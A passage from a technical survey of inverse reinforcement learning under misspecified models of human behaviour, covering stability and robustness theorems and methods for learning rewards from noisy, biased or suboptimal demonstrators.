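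One instability theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, such as choosing steering angles. For any dataset, any behavioural model and any ε above zero, there could be a person whose worst-case divergence from the model is below ε, yet the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half its largest possible value. The recorded actions also have the highest probability density for this person, so the error does not come from an unlucky sample in the obvious sense.

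The proof constructs such a person as follows:

1. Find the parameters θ̂ that the learner infers from the data.
2. Choose "true" parameters θ that are far from θ̂.
3. Let the person behave exactly as the model predicts for every reward except θ. Under θ, the person also has a very strong liking for a tiny interval around each recorded action.

A learner whose model of the person included this liking would infer θ from the data. But the intervals can be so narrow that the person rarely acts inside them, which keeps the divergence small.

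Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a person who chooses one number between 0 and 1. Low values of θ favour low numbers and high values favour high ones. The person's θ is close to 0, but they overweight one tiny interval by a factor of 10⁹. Suppose the interval is 10⁻¹² wide and lies around 0.99. If the learner observes a single choice of 0.99, it infers that θ is close to 1, which is almost as wrong as possible. Yet the person chooses a number in that interval only about six times in 10,000, and the divergence is about 0.01.

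Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. The person's quirk has to match the recorded actions exactly, as if someone had designed the person after seeing the data. The data are also unrepresentative, because the person rarely does anything like the recorded actions. The construction depends on continuous actions. With only four possible actions, the most likely one has a probability of at least 25%, so a model that gave it almost no probability would have a large divergence.

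### When a better model guarantees a better reward

The stability theorem of Hong and colleagues gives an upper limit on the average error:

E[ ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ] ≤ (2/c) × weighted divergence

Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error. The theorem requires the action probabilities to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, so a plot of the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward parameter must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least c. The log-likelihood of any dataset then has a single peak, which is sharper when c is larger.

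With unlimited data, the learner picks the θ̂ that minimises the divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions. Let K be the divergence at the true θ. The divergence at θ̂ is at least zero, so the two differ by at most K. If θ̂ is a distance d from the true θ, strong log-concavity with constant c means that the divergence is at least (c/2)d² higher at the true θ than at θ̂. Therefore d² is at most 2K/c.

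This argument requires only the learner's model to be log-concave, which a designer can check. Hong and colleagues also require the real person's policy to be log-concave, but nobody knows that policy. Their published proof is longer, and one step drops a term by assuming it is non-negative, though it can be negative, so the shorter argument is a safer basis for the bound.

The value of c depends heavily on which rewards the learner considers possible. In the running example with β = 1, the curvature is 0.656 p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the far option. If x can lie between 0 and 3, c is 0.10, and the squared error for the noisy myopic person is at most 6.5. This bound is informative because the actual squared error is 4.3. If x can be as high as 8, the model predicts almost certain choices at the top of the range, and c falls to 0.0027. The bound then rises to about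 250, although no squared error within that range could exceed 25.

Hong and colleagues explain that, under the condition, an action that has become less attractive as a parameter rises should not become more attractive again as the parameter rises further. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better will never make them choose vanilla.

They also give a counterexample, a 3 × 3 grid in which a sensible person violates the condition. From the centre cell, going up is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Someone who usually goes up might therefore have a very low θ or a very high one. The log-likelihood from this cell has two peaks, and a small change in the person's behaviour elsewhere could move the estimate from one to the other.

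Skalse and Abate object that strong log-concavity is an opaque condition and that Hong and colleagues do not show whether it usually holds. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the bound when the condition fails could lead to catastrophically bad inferences without anyone noticing.

### What the bound is worth for a wrong discount factor

Hong and colleagues also limit the divergence that particular biases can cause when the person and the model both follow the soft Bellman equations. Let |A| be the number of actions and R the largest absolute reward. If the person is wrong about the transition probabilities, the divergence is at most

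2 |A| R Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where Δ is the largest total difference between the believed and true probabilities for any action. If the person's discount factor is γ_p and the learner assumes γ_f, the divergence is at most

2 |A| R |γ_f − γ_p| / ((1 − γ_f)(1 − γ_p)).

If there are four actions, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the true one is 0.8, the limit is 8 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 40.

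This number gives no information. With these rewards and a discount factor of 0.9, the soft values of two actions in the same state can differ by at most 20. The model therefore gives every action a probability of at least about e⁻²¹, and the divergence cannot exceed 21.1 for any person, even one who always takes the worst action. In the running example, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the formula's limit of 96 is similarly far above the actual divergence of 0.33.

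The formulas are more useful for showing how the limit changes. It is proportional to the error in the discount factor, and it rises steeply as either discount factor approaches 1. With a true discount factor of 0.899 instead of 0.8, the limit would be 0.8. The stability theorem then multiplies this limit by 2/c, which may be large.

### Simulations with one unknown number

Because the formulas are loose, the simulations are better evidence about ordinary biases. Hong and colleagues first used three 8 × 4 gridworlds. A goal is worth 3, a closer waypoint is worth 1, and lava cells trap anyone who enters them. Moves go in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The learner is given everything except the value of the goal, for which the candidates are 64 values between 1 and 4. Its model of the demonstrator plans with the correct probabilities and a discount factor of 0.98.

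Some demonstrators underestimated the chance of going astray, so they favoured the distant goal even when the waypoint was much safer. Others discounted too heavily and favoured the waypoint. In all three grids, small divergences came with small errors in the goal's value, and the error grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased. The divergence was a more reliable guide to the error than the size of the bias was. Misjudging the chance of going astray caused a larger error in the reward in one grid than in the other two, but it also changed the demonstrator's behaviour more in that grid.

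The next experiment used a version of Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observed actions. One group of demonstrators had false beliefs about how strongly the engines accelerate the craft, and another had stopped training before mastering the task. The results followed the same pattern for both groups and for a policy fitted to human players.

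These tests suggest that ordinary biases do not resemble the adversarial quirk in the instability theorem. However, in each test the learner had to infer only one number, and different values of it led to visibly different behaviour. Most rewards have many unknown parts, some of which have no effect on what the person does.

### Which mistakes do no harm

In 2023, Skalse and Abate asked which errors in a behavioural model do no harm at all. Let D be the person's real planner and f the learner's model. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward r̂ such that f(r̂) = D(r), where r is the true reward. The model f is robust to misspecification with D if four conditions hold:

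- Whenever f(r̂) = D(r), the rewards r̂ and r are equivalent.
- If the person really did follow f, the learner would also infer an equivalent reward.
- Every policy that D can produce is one that f can produce, so some reward always fits.
- f and D are different.

"Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The stricter definition excludes models that work only because the person happens not to make the mistakes the model fails to account for.

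A lemma describes every planner that meets this definition. If f satisfies the second condition, it is robust to D exactly when

D(r) = f(t(r)),

where t replaces each reward by an equivalent one, and D differs from f. The person may therefore depart from the model only by acting as the model predicts for an equivalent reward.

To prove this, suppose f is robust to D. For each true reward r, some reward t(r) fits the person's policy under f. By the first condition, t(r) is equivalent to r, so t has the required property. Conversely, suppose D(r) = f(t(r)) and the learner infers r̂. Then f(r̂) = f(t(r)), so r̂ is equivalent to t(r) by the second condition. Since t(r) is equivalent to r, r̂ is too.

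For example, a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, so it does no harm by either standard.

By applying the lemma to the standard models, Skalse and Abate obtained the following results:

| Learner's model | Errors that leave the optimal policies correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | any planner that gives every action some probability and the best actions the most | a wrong β |
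| Maximum causal entropy | a wrong entropy weight, and others with no simple description | a wrong entropy weight |
| Optimality | none | none |

The result for Boltzmann rationality explains why, in the earlier table of noisy demonstrators, the learner made the right choice whenever the person took the far option more than half the time. Even 51% would have been enough, because the learner would infer that x is 1.28, just above the threshold of 1.23.

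A learner that assumes maximum causal entropy can fail even when the person takes the best action most often. Suppose the far reward is 1.5, and the person can reach it from the halfway point by either of two identical paths. Setting out is worth 1.22, compared with 1 for the near option. A person who chooses noisily based on optimal Q-values, with β = 1, sets out 55% of the time. The learner attributes part of this preference to having two paths, so it infers that the far reward is only 0.73 and takes the near option.

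A learner that assumes the demonstrator is optimal has no guaranteed tolerance for error in that assumption. The model already predicts the same behaviour for any two rewards with the same optimal policies, so any planner that differs from the assumed one must sometimes lead to a wrong inference or to behaviour that no reward can explain. A learner can still do well without this guarantee. In Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, one that assumed optimality did well with several biased demonstrators.

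In their longer paper of November 2024, Skalse and Abate suggest that many future models will also tolerate errors in their noise parameter. If a model's predictions change continuously with the reward but never depend on its scale, the model must predict the same policy for every reward, because any reward can be shrunk towards zero without changing the prediction. A useful continuous model therefore has to respond to scale for at least some rewards, and changes of scale are harmless.

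### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove this for the discount factor in every behavioural model whose predictions are unaffected by potential shaping, and for the transition probabilities in every behavioural model whose predictions are unaffected by redistribution over next states. The only exception for the discount factor is an environment in which actions do not affect what happens next.

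The running example shows how a wrong discount factor causes trouble. Let the person receive b for setting out towards the far option and x for arriving, with the near option still worth 1. A person with a discount factor of 0.5 values the far option at b + 0.25x. Consider two such people:

- Anna has b = 0 and x = 3.
- Ben has b = 1.5 and x = −3, so he enjoys setting out and dreads arriving.

Anna and Ben both value the far option at 0.75 and take it 44% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the far option is worth 2.43 for Anna and −0.93 for Ben. A learner that assumes 0.9 chooses the near option for both, which is right for Ben but leaves Anna 1.43 worse off. No other rule would do better for both, because their behaviour is identical.

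Skalse and Abate illustrate the effect of wrong transition probabilities with a grid in which the reward depends only on the direction of each move. One reward gives 1 for moving right, whether straight or diagonally, and −1 for moving left. Another gives −1 for moving straight right, 2 for moving diagonally right, and the opposite amounts for moving left. Vertical moves earn nothing under either reward. On slippery ground, an attempt to move right goes straight or along either diagonal with equal probability, so it earns 1 on average under both rewards. A demonstrator who plans for slippery ground therefore behaves identically under both. On firm ground, an attempt to move right always goes straight, so moving right is still best under the first reward, but moving left is best under the second.

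Skalse and Abate found in 2024 that a discount factor close to the true one does not guarantee a reward with a similar ranking of policies, contrary to what they had supposed in 2023. They replaced "equivalent" in their definition with "within a distance ε", using the STARC distance between policy rankings, which runs from 0 to 1. However close the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are to the true ones, no model of the kind described above is robust for any ε below 0.5, the distance between the true reward and a constant one.

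The proof follows the pattern of Anna and Ben. If the demonstrator's discount factor differs from the one used for scoring, some reward affects the score but not the demonstrator's behaviour, and the same is true of its negative. These two rewards are at distance 1 from each other, and the learner has to give the same answer for both, so its answer is at least 0.5 away from one of them. If the learner's discount factor differs instead, its model predicts the same behaviour for both rewards.

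As the error in the learner's model shrinks, the examples need larger rewards that almost cancel out. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.89 and the learner assumes 0.9. One person with x = 100 and b = −78.21 and another with x = −100 and b = 80.21 are both indifferent between near and far. With a discount factor of 0.9, the far option is worth 2.79 for the first and −0.79 for the second. If x had to lie between −3 and 3, the inferred value of the far option would be off by at most 0.05.

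### Small changes in behaviour

Skalse and Abate also consider a person whose policy always stays close to the model's prediction, whatever the cause of the difference. They prove that a model is robust to all such small differences exactly when it assigns clearly different policies to clearly different rewards. If it doesn't, two very different rewards can have almost the same predicted policy. A person could then behave as the model predicts, except with those two policies swapped. Their behaviour would barely differ from the prediction, but the learner would mistake each reward for the other.

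They then show that no continuous model passes this test when STARC is used to measure the distance between rewards. Suppose the near option is worth 1 and the far option is worth either 1.01 or 0.99. With β = 1, the person takes the far option 50.2% or 49.8% of the time. These policies are almost the same, but the two rewards favor opposite options and are at the maximum STARC distance of 1.

In this example, however, the wrong choice loses only 0.01. Even a learner with the correct model would need roughly 150,000 observations to tell with confidence that a far option worth 1.01 was the better one, so the difficulty has little to do with misspecification. In the longer paper, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their basic proof concerns only rewards very close to zero, and that such rewards may be unlikely.

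Setting a minimum size for rewards doesn't solve the problem, because adding the same large potential-shaping term to both rewards makes them larger without affecting behaviour. Setting a minimum size for the part of the reward that affects decisions would help. Under Boltzmann rationality, rewards that differ in this part always produce different policies. If the size of this part also has an upper limit, a standard continuity argument shows that sufficiently small changes in the policy cause only small STARC errors.

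### Where the two sides disagree

The most important difference between the two analyses is whether the data can determine the reward. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits best and treat ambiguity as a separate problem, while Skalse and Abate point out that several rewards usually fit equally well.

Strong log-concavity rules out this ambiguity. If two different rewards gave every action the same probability, log-concavity would require a reward halfway between them to make every action more probable, which is impossible because probabilities add up to 1. If the learner has to infer both b and x from the choice between near and far, the likelihood is the same for every pair with the same total b + 0.81x, as with Anna and Ben. The value of c is then zero, and the stability theorem gives no limit on the error. If the learner knows that b is 0, Ben is ruled out and the bound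 of 6.5 applies. The two groups' theorems are therefore consistent, because they cover different versions of this example.

Skalse and Abate recognise that restricting the possible rewards can remove their counterexamples. For instance, if only one transition in the environment carries any reward, a wrong discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. But the designer must be sure that the restricted set contains the person's true reward. Villin and colleagues' bound for slightly mistaken demonstrators also depends on a restriction, since it treats the demonstrators' mistakes as the result of pursuing one slightly wrong reward.

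The groups also cover different risks. The stability theorem averages over datasets and over the states that the person visits. Under Skalse and Abate's definition, a single pair of rewards can make a model fail, even if the model works for almost every other reward. They also describe a weaker requirement. If the true reward belongs to some set with a probability of 95%, the model is robust within that set, and the learner always chooses from the set when it can, then the inferred reward is close to the true one at least 95% of the time. Hong and colleagues' instability theorem is also a worst-case result, and it supports the warning that a small difference in behaviour does not by itself guarantee a small error in the reward.

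Finally, the groups measure error differently. When the far options are worth 1.01 and 0.99, the error is tiny by Hong and colleagues' parameter distance but maximal by Skalse and Abate's STARC distance, even though a person who followed the learner's advice and picked the wrong option would lose little.

Skalse and Abate show that IRL has no general guarantee, and they recommend using it cautiously, checking learned rewards and combining demonstrations with other data. They do not show that large errors are common. Neither group measured how often people's real preferences resemble the worst cases, and Skalse and Abate leave experiments on this to future work. Their theorems assume unlimited data and do not cover hyperbolic discounting. A designer can calculate c for a given model and set of rewards before collecting data. A value near zero means that some part of the reward is vulnerable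 to errors in the model.

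## Methods built for imperfect demonstrators

Nobody has a fully correct model of human behaviour, so several groups have built IRL methods that allow for suboptimal demonstrators. Some methods estimate how unreliable a demonstrator is and weight the evidence accordingly. Others replace the behavioural model with a ranking of the demonstrations, or with a limit on how much value each demonstrator loses compared with optimal behaviour. All of these methods need information beyond the behaviour itself.

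### Fitting the noise level

The smallest change is to keep Boltzmann rationality but measure β instead of assuming it. Ghosal and colleagues add a calibration phase, in which they tell the person which reward to pursue and then find the β that makes the person's choices most probable. The learner then uses this β to infer the unknown reward. Each kind of feedback gets its own β, because answering a comparison is usually easier than giving a demonstration.

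The experiments tested the fitted β in gridworlds with 1,000 candidate rewards. The learner saw five pieces of feedback for each of four calibration rewards, then five for the unknown one. When the simulated person was very noisy, the fitted β led to much lower regret than the default of 1 and did about as well as the true β.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. The probability of a mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as β rises. In the running example, if a person has x = 3, the probability that they hastily take the near option is 19% under β = 1, 5% under β = 2 and 0.08% under β = 5. A learner with too high a β therefore rejects the true reward after very few mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues also argue that a low β is harmless with an optimal person, because the true reward still fits best. Their proof omits the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and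 the claim can fail. If the person always takes the far option, the best-fitting x is the largest one allowed, though the learner still makes the right decision.

Fitting β also helped with some systematic biases. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three of Chan and colleagues' biased planners, with added noise. The fitted β lowered regret for myopic planners and for those that care mainly about peak rewards, but not for optimistic ones. A learner with the correct model of the bias often did much better than one with a fitted β. For optimistic planners, the best β varied from one reward to another, so a value fitted during calibration was often wrong later. When myopia was severe, with a discount factor of 0.1, the Boltzmann model fitted the behaviour well, but about equally well under every candidate reward.

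A fitted β can help with a bias it doesn't represent, and the running example shows why. Suppose the experimenter pays the noisy myopic person 8 for the far option. The person values it at 2 and takes it 73% of the time. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 values it at 6.48, treats the near choices as noise, and fits β = 0.18. The person then makes ten choices with x at its real value of 3, and takes the far option in four of them. If the learner began with all values of x from 0 to 8 equally likely, its posterior mean for x is now 2.7, so it takes the far option. With β = 1, the mean would have been 0.98, and the learner would have taken the near option.

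The low β protects the learner only by making it update slowly on the evidence. After 100 choices, 44 of them for the far option, its average x is 0.95 and it switches to the near option as well.

The learner could have measured the person's myopia from the calibration data if its model had allowed for discounting. Under a discount factor of g, the log-odds of a far choice are β(g²x − 1). The person's log-odds are 1 when the experimenter pays 8 and −0.25 when the experimenter pays 3, and only β = 1 and g = 0.5 produce both. Shah and colleagues apply the same idea to the whole planning procedure by training planners on known rewards.

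β also affects which questions a learner should ask. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations carry the most information when the person is highly rational, and comparisons when the person is noisy, even if β is the same for both. A noisy demonstrator often picks one of the many options that reveal nothing about the reward, whereas a comparison can leave those options out. When simulated people had a β of 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, a learner that assumed 1 for both asked for the wrong kind of feedback.

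### A separate level for each answer or each feature

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* gives every preference label in RLHF its own β, because some labels reflect cognitive biases. In one well-known error, people read a description of a politically active woman called Linda and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. The method asks a language model, the judge, for the probability D that a person's chosen answer reflects such a bias. It then sets

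β = 1 / (1 + exp(k(D − c))),

where c is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and c = 0.5, a label with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02.

The main test used a dataset of about 29,000 questions designed to provoke 29 biases. The researchers constructed the labels without annotators, so that three out of four marked the biased answer as preferred, then fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on the resulting reward. The untuned model answered correctly 42.4% of the time. Fine-tuning with a fixed β of 1 cut this to 1.8%, and other fixed values did about as badly. With a separate β for each label, accuracy rose to 67.6%.

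A fixed β could not have helped, because it scales the right and wrong labels equally and leaves the wrong ones in the majority. For a single question with three biased labels for each correct one, the reward model comes to favour the correct answer only if the correct label has more than three times the β of the biased ones. With five biased labels, it needs more than five times. Accuracy followed this pattern, falling from 82.7% with equal numbers of each label to 53.5% with five biased labels for each correct one.

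The method's gains depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four it recognised less than 55% of the time. The judge also needed 20 annotated examples of each bias, because its verdicts on some biases were systematically backwards. A low β only discards a label, so the method has nothing to learn from if every annotator makes the same mistake.

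A person may also attend to some aspects of a task and neglect others. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each reward feature i its own βᵢ, so that a trajectory τ has a probability proportional to

exp( Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ) ),

where θᵢ is the feature's weight and φᵢ(τ) its total along the trajectory. Someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget the laptop nearby. The demonstrations reveal only the product βᵢθᵢ, so the robot can't tell whether the person forgot the laptop or doesn't care about it.

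The robot therefore tells the person which features they seem to have neglected and requests new demonstrations that take those features into account. To identify them, it measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations, since a feature varies less when people attend to it, and compares this variation with simulations in which the feature did or did not matter. When it fits the reward, it assigns a high β to the neglected features in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones. In simulations with a robot arm, the demonstrator first gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features. Up to five targeted demonstrations then generally recovered the reward faster than demonstrations about randomly chosen features. The simulated demonstrator followed the formula exactly and always attended to the features the robot named.

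### Estimating each demonstrator's expertise

When several people demonstrate the same task, the differences between them contain information about who is reliable. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, describe a method called IRLEED that uses these differences. It needs to know who gave each demonstration but not how good anyone is. Each demonstrator i has a noise level βᵢ and a reward error eᵢ, and acts as if the reward were

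rᵢ(s, a) = (θ + eᵢ) · φ(s, a),

where θ holds the true weights, which everyone shares. The demonstrator's policy is

πᵢ(a | s) ∝ exp(βᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)),

where Qᵢ is the soft Q-function for rᵢ.

The learner fits all of these quantities by maximum likelihood. Let Fᵢ be the demonstrator's observed feature counts and F(πᵢ) the counts that the model predicts. The gradients are

- for the shared weights θ: Σ βᵢ (Fᵢ − F(πᵢ)), summed over demonstrators;
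- for the reward error eᵢ: βᵢ (Fᵢ − F(πᵢ));
- for the noise level βᵢ: (θ + eᵢ) · (Fᵢ − F(πᵢ)).

Precise demonstrators have more influence on θ. If the model's policy earns more than demonstrator i did, measured by that demonstrator's own apparent reward, the learner lowers βᵢ, its estimate of the demonstrator's precision.

The likelihood alone cannot separate θ from the errors, because the learner could set θ to zero and explain each person entirely by eᵢ. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore add a penalty on large errors. With known noise levels and a small penalty on squared errors, the fitted θ is the average of the rewards that the demonstrators appear to have. In the running example, the noisy myopic person appears to have x = 0.93 and the unbiased person x = 3. One of each gives an average of 1.96, which leads to the right choice. If everyone is myopic, the average is 0.93 and the learner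 chooses wrongly. The method can correct errors that differ between people, but it treats an error they all share as part of the reward.

The gridworld simulations suited the method in this respect, because Beliaev and Pedarsani drew the reward errors at random around zero. With five demonstrators and 121 combinations of noise and error, the policies from IRLEED earned 30.3% more reward on average than those from maximum entropy IRL, which treats all demonstrations as the work of one expert. The advantage was largest when the demonstrators had large reward errors and little noise. In the game Lunar Lander, with three demonstrators who were both noisy and wrong about the values of actions, IRLEED scored 1.28 times as much as the best demonstrator, while IQ, an IRL method that ignores differences between demonstrators, scored 0.68 times as much.

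Another test, on two Atari games, mixed recordings of a trained expert policy with recordings of skilled human players. The scores below also include ILEED, an earlier method based on behaviour cloning that estimates expertise without accounting for how actions affect later states.

| Game and training data | ILEED | IQ | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, expert policy only | 783 | 754 | 768 |
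| Space Invaders, expert policy and people | 802 | 755 | 910 |
| Qbert, expert policy only | 5,926 | 8,092 | 8,049 |
| Qbert, expert policy and people | 5,511 | 8,182 | 9,336 |

On the mixed data, IRLEED scored 17% higher on average than IQ and 41% higher than ILEED. The human recordings differed from the simulator in colour and frame rate, so part of the gain may come from handling mismatched data rather than human error. On the human recordings alone, every method scored badly.

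Beliaev and Pedarsani do not prove that IRLEED recovers a better reward than ordinary IRL. Outside the gridworld, they measured only how well the policies performed.

### Learning from rankings

A learner can avoid modelling the demonstrators if someone ranks their attempts from worst to best. T-REX, which Daniel Brown and colleagues published in 2019, uses the exponential formula for comparisons to train a reward function to give the better trajectory in each ranked pair a higher total. Suppose three robots walk one, two and three metres and are ranked by distance. The learner can infer that distance earns reward and plan a walk of ten metres, which nobody demonstrated. However, if the robots that walked further also leaned further forward, a reward for leaning fits the ranking just as well.

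D-REX needs no human ranking. It clones the demonstrator's policy, adds increasing amounts of noise to the clone, and ranks the noisier versions lower.

T-REX relies on the judgement of whoever ranks the trajectories, not that of the demonstrators. Someone who ranks the far option above the near one tells the learner that x is above 1.23, even if every demonstrator is myopic. If the myopic person does the ranking, the rankings have the same bias. D-REX instead requires the demonstrator to do better than chance. In the running example, a myopic person whose choices have no noise does worse than chance, so adding noise to a policy cloned from this person improves it, and D-REX ranks the versions in the wrong order.

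According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, the theory behind these methods gives conditions for outperforming the demonstrators, but does not guarantee recovering the rewards that make the best policy optimal. Demonstrators also cannot be ranked when they are equally good overall but specialise in different tasks. Later work combined rankings with other data. For example, a 2023 method uses both expert demonstrations and recorded preferences, and treats learning as a game between a reward and a policy.

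### Limits on suboptimality in place of a behavioural model

Another family of methods returns the feasible reward set, which contains every reward consistent with the behaviour. This set is large when the only demonstrator is optimal. Poiani and colleagues show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) that adding suboptimal demonstrators can make it smaller.

In the running example, an optimal person takes the far option, which implies only that x is at least 1.23. Suppose a second person takes the near option, and the learner knows that this person loses at most 1.43 in value. The near option loses 0.81x − 1, so the second person's mistake shows that x is at most 3, an upper limit that the optimal person's choice could not provide.

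Poiani and colleagues still need the optimal demonstrator, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* removes this requirement. It describes each demonstrator k by an occupancy measure dₖ, the discounted share of time that the demonstrator spends on each state-action pair. The value of the demonstrator's policy, multiplied by 1 − γ, is then r · dₖ, and the demonstrator's loss under a reward r is

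loss(r, dₖ) = max r · d − r · dₖ,

where the maximum runs over the occupancy measures of all policies. The designer declares a limit εₖ on each demonstrator's loss. The feasible set contains every reward that respects all the limits:

loss(r, dₖ) ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k.

The rewards must also be non-negative and add up to 1. All the conditions are linear, so standard software can search the set in small environments.

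The method requires a limit on how much value each demonstrator loses, but not the reason for the loss, such as haste, myopia or ignorance. The limits must be right, however. If the person who took the near option is assumed to lose at most 1, the upper bound on x is 2.47, which excludes the true value. If the assumed limit is 2, x can be as high as 3.7.

### When more demonstrators help

Each new demonstrator adds a condition that rewards must satisfy, so the feasible set can shrink but never grow. It shrinks exactly when the new demonstrator would fall short of optimal by more than the declared limit under some reward in the current set.

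The paper also gives a simpler condition that guarantees shrinkage. Let Z be the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and let α be the share of time that the new demonstrator spends outside them. The set shrinks if

ε < α/Z.

A reward of 1/Z on every pair already visited and zero elsewhere shows why. Every earlier demonstrator is optimal under this reward, so the reward belongs to the current set. The new demonstrator loses α/Z under it, so a limit below α/Z removes the reward from the set. With 100 visited pairs and α = 0.2, the limit must be below 0.002. This looks strict partly because the rewards add up to 1, which makes the average reward very small.

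Shrinking the set is useful only if the remaining rewards are good. Let d* be the occupancy measure of the truly optimal policy. The paper defines the gap as the largest loss of d* under any reward in the set, which is the worst-case form of the reversed measure. Two theorems bound this gap.

The closeness theorem says that the gap is at most

‖d − d*‖₁ + ε,

where d is any mixture of the demonstrators' occupancy measures, ε is the same mixture of their limits, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. This follows because the mixture loses at most ε under every feasible reward, and no reward exceeds 1. The theorem is useful when someone is nearly optimal. It helps little otherwise, because if only one policy is optimal, no mixture of other policies can reproduce it.

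The coverage theorem does not need a nearly optimal demonstrator. Take any wrong reward r̃ under which the optimal policy loses more than δ. The theorem requires a reward r′ that makes the optimal policy optimal, and a demonstrator k such that:

- moving from r′ to r̃ increases the optimal policy's lead over demonstrator k;
- under r′, the demonstrator's loss is within δ of the limit εₖ.

If such a pair exists for every wrong reward, the gap is at most δ. The proof takes one line:

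loss(r̃, dₖ) = loss(r̃, d*) + r̃ · (d* − dₖ) > δ + r′ · (d* − dₖ) = δ + loss(r′, dₖ) ≥ εₖ.

Under the wrong reward, demonstrator k's loss would exceed the limit, so the set excludes that reward. The second requirement also means the declared limits must be nearly exact.

The set of possible rewards can include the exact opposite of the true reward even when at least one person gets each decision right. Suppose a task has two decisions, each with a right option worth 0.5 and a wrong one worth nothing. One person gets only the first right and another only the second, so each loses 0.5. If the reward is reversed, so that only the wrong options are worth 0.5, each person still loses 0.5, and the set includes the reversed reward. With four decisions worth 0.25 each, and four people who each make one mistake, the limit on each person's loss is 0.25. Each person would lose 0.75 under the reversed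 reward, so the set excludes it.

### Choosing one reward from the set

The feasible set always includes a constant reward. To avoid such useless answers, the method picks the feasible reward that maximises

r · (average demonstrator − baseline),

where the baseline is the occupancy measure of a policy that the designer believes to be much worse than the demonstrators, such as random choice. This step brings back an assumption about the demonstrators. If the only demonstrator is the person who always takes the near option, the feasible values of x run from 0 to 3, and the rule picks 0 because that makes the near option look best compared with random choice. The true answer was in the set, but the rule assumes that demonstrators beat the baseline, and this person does worse than random.

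The main experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that each move anyone who enters to another cell. Each demonstrator planned optimally with the portals it knew about, as if the others did not exist. In one version, demonstrator k knew the first k portals, so the last demonstrator was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal. The learner received 100 trajectories from each demonstrator and used a limit of 0.1 for all of them. The scores are the truly optimal policy's loss under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

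| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each of the 20 demonstrators knew only one portal, 19 of them walked past any given portal. The maximum entropy method treated this common mistake as a preference, so adding demonstrators hardly helped. The feasible-set method needed only one person to demonstrate each portal. A ranking-based method did worse than both. A constant reward would score a perfect 0, so the low scores are informative only because the selection rule disfavors such rewards.

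The paper also tested a version for large problems, which replaces the strict conditions with penalties and represents the reward with a neural network. The task was to solve arithmetic problems by calling tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool and made dummy calls in place of the others. The learner was the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B with an added output for scoring responses. The test measured how often the model scored the correct response above one with at most one wrong call.

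The feasible-set method did so 70.2% of the time on average, rising from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five. Maximum entropy did so only 32.3% of the time, worse than the 50% a constant score would get, because most of the calls it had learned from were dummies. This test gives more direct evidence than the grid scores, though it covers only small errors in short responses.

The designer has to supply ε. If ε is unknown, the paper suggests tuning it by starting with a generous limit and lowering it while checking performance on validation data. That requires some other way to tell good performance from bad.

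### Demonstrators who are still learning

The methods described so far treat a demonstrator's policy as fixed. But a person who is new to a task improves with practice, so early mistakes may be weak evidence of what the person wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* analyses two kinds of improving demonstrator.

A no-regret demonstrator's total loss after T choices is at most f(T), which grows more slowly than T. A learner can do nearly as well by copying the demonstrator's previous action. At each step, it infers a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for all others, then takes the action with the highest inferred reward. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner's total loss is at most 1 + f(T). With several states, the learner copies the demonstrator's last action in each state, and the bound becomes the number of states plus f(T).

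No method can do better in general. A person who always takes the same action has no regret whether that action is the only good one or all actions are equally good. The behavior is identical in both cases, so any reward the learner infers has a large error in at least one of them, and more observations don't help.

The second kind of demonstrator chooses by the Boltzmann formula from an estimate of the rewards that gradually approaches the truth. The learner counts how often the person has taken each action and works backwards from the frequencies:

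R(a) = (1/β) × (log p(a) − average of log p over all actions),

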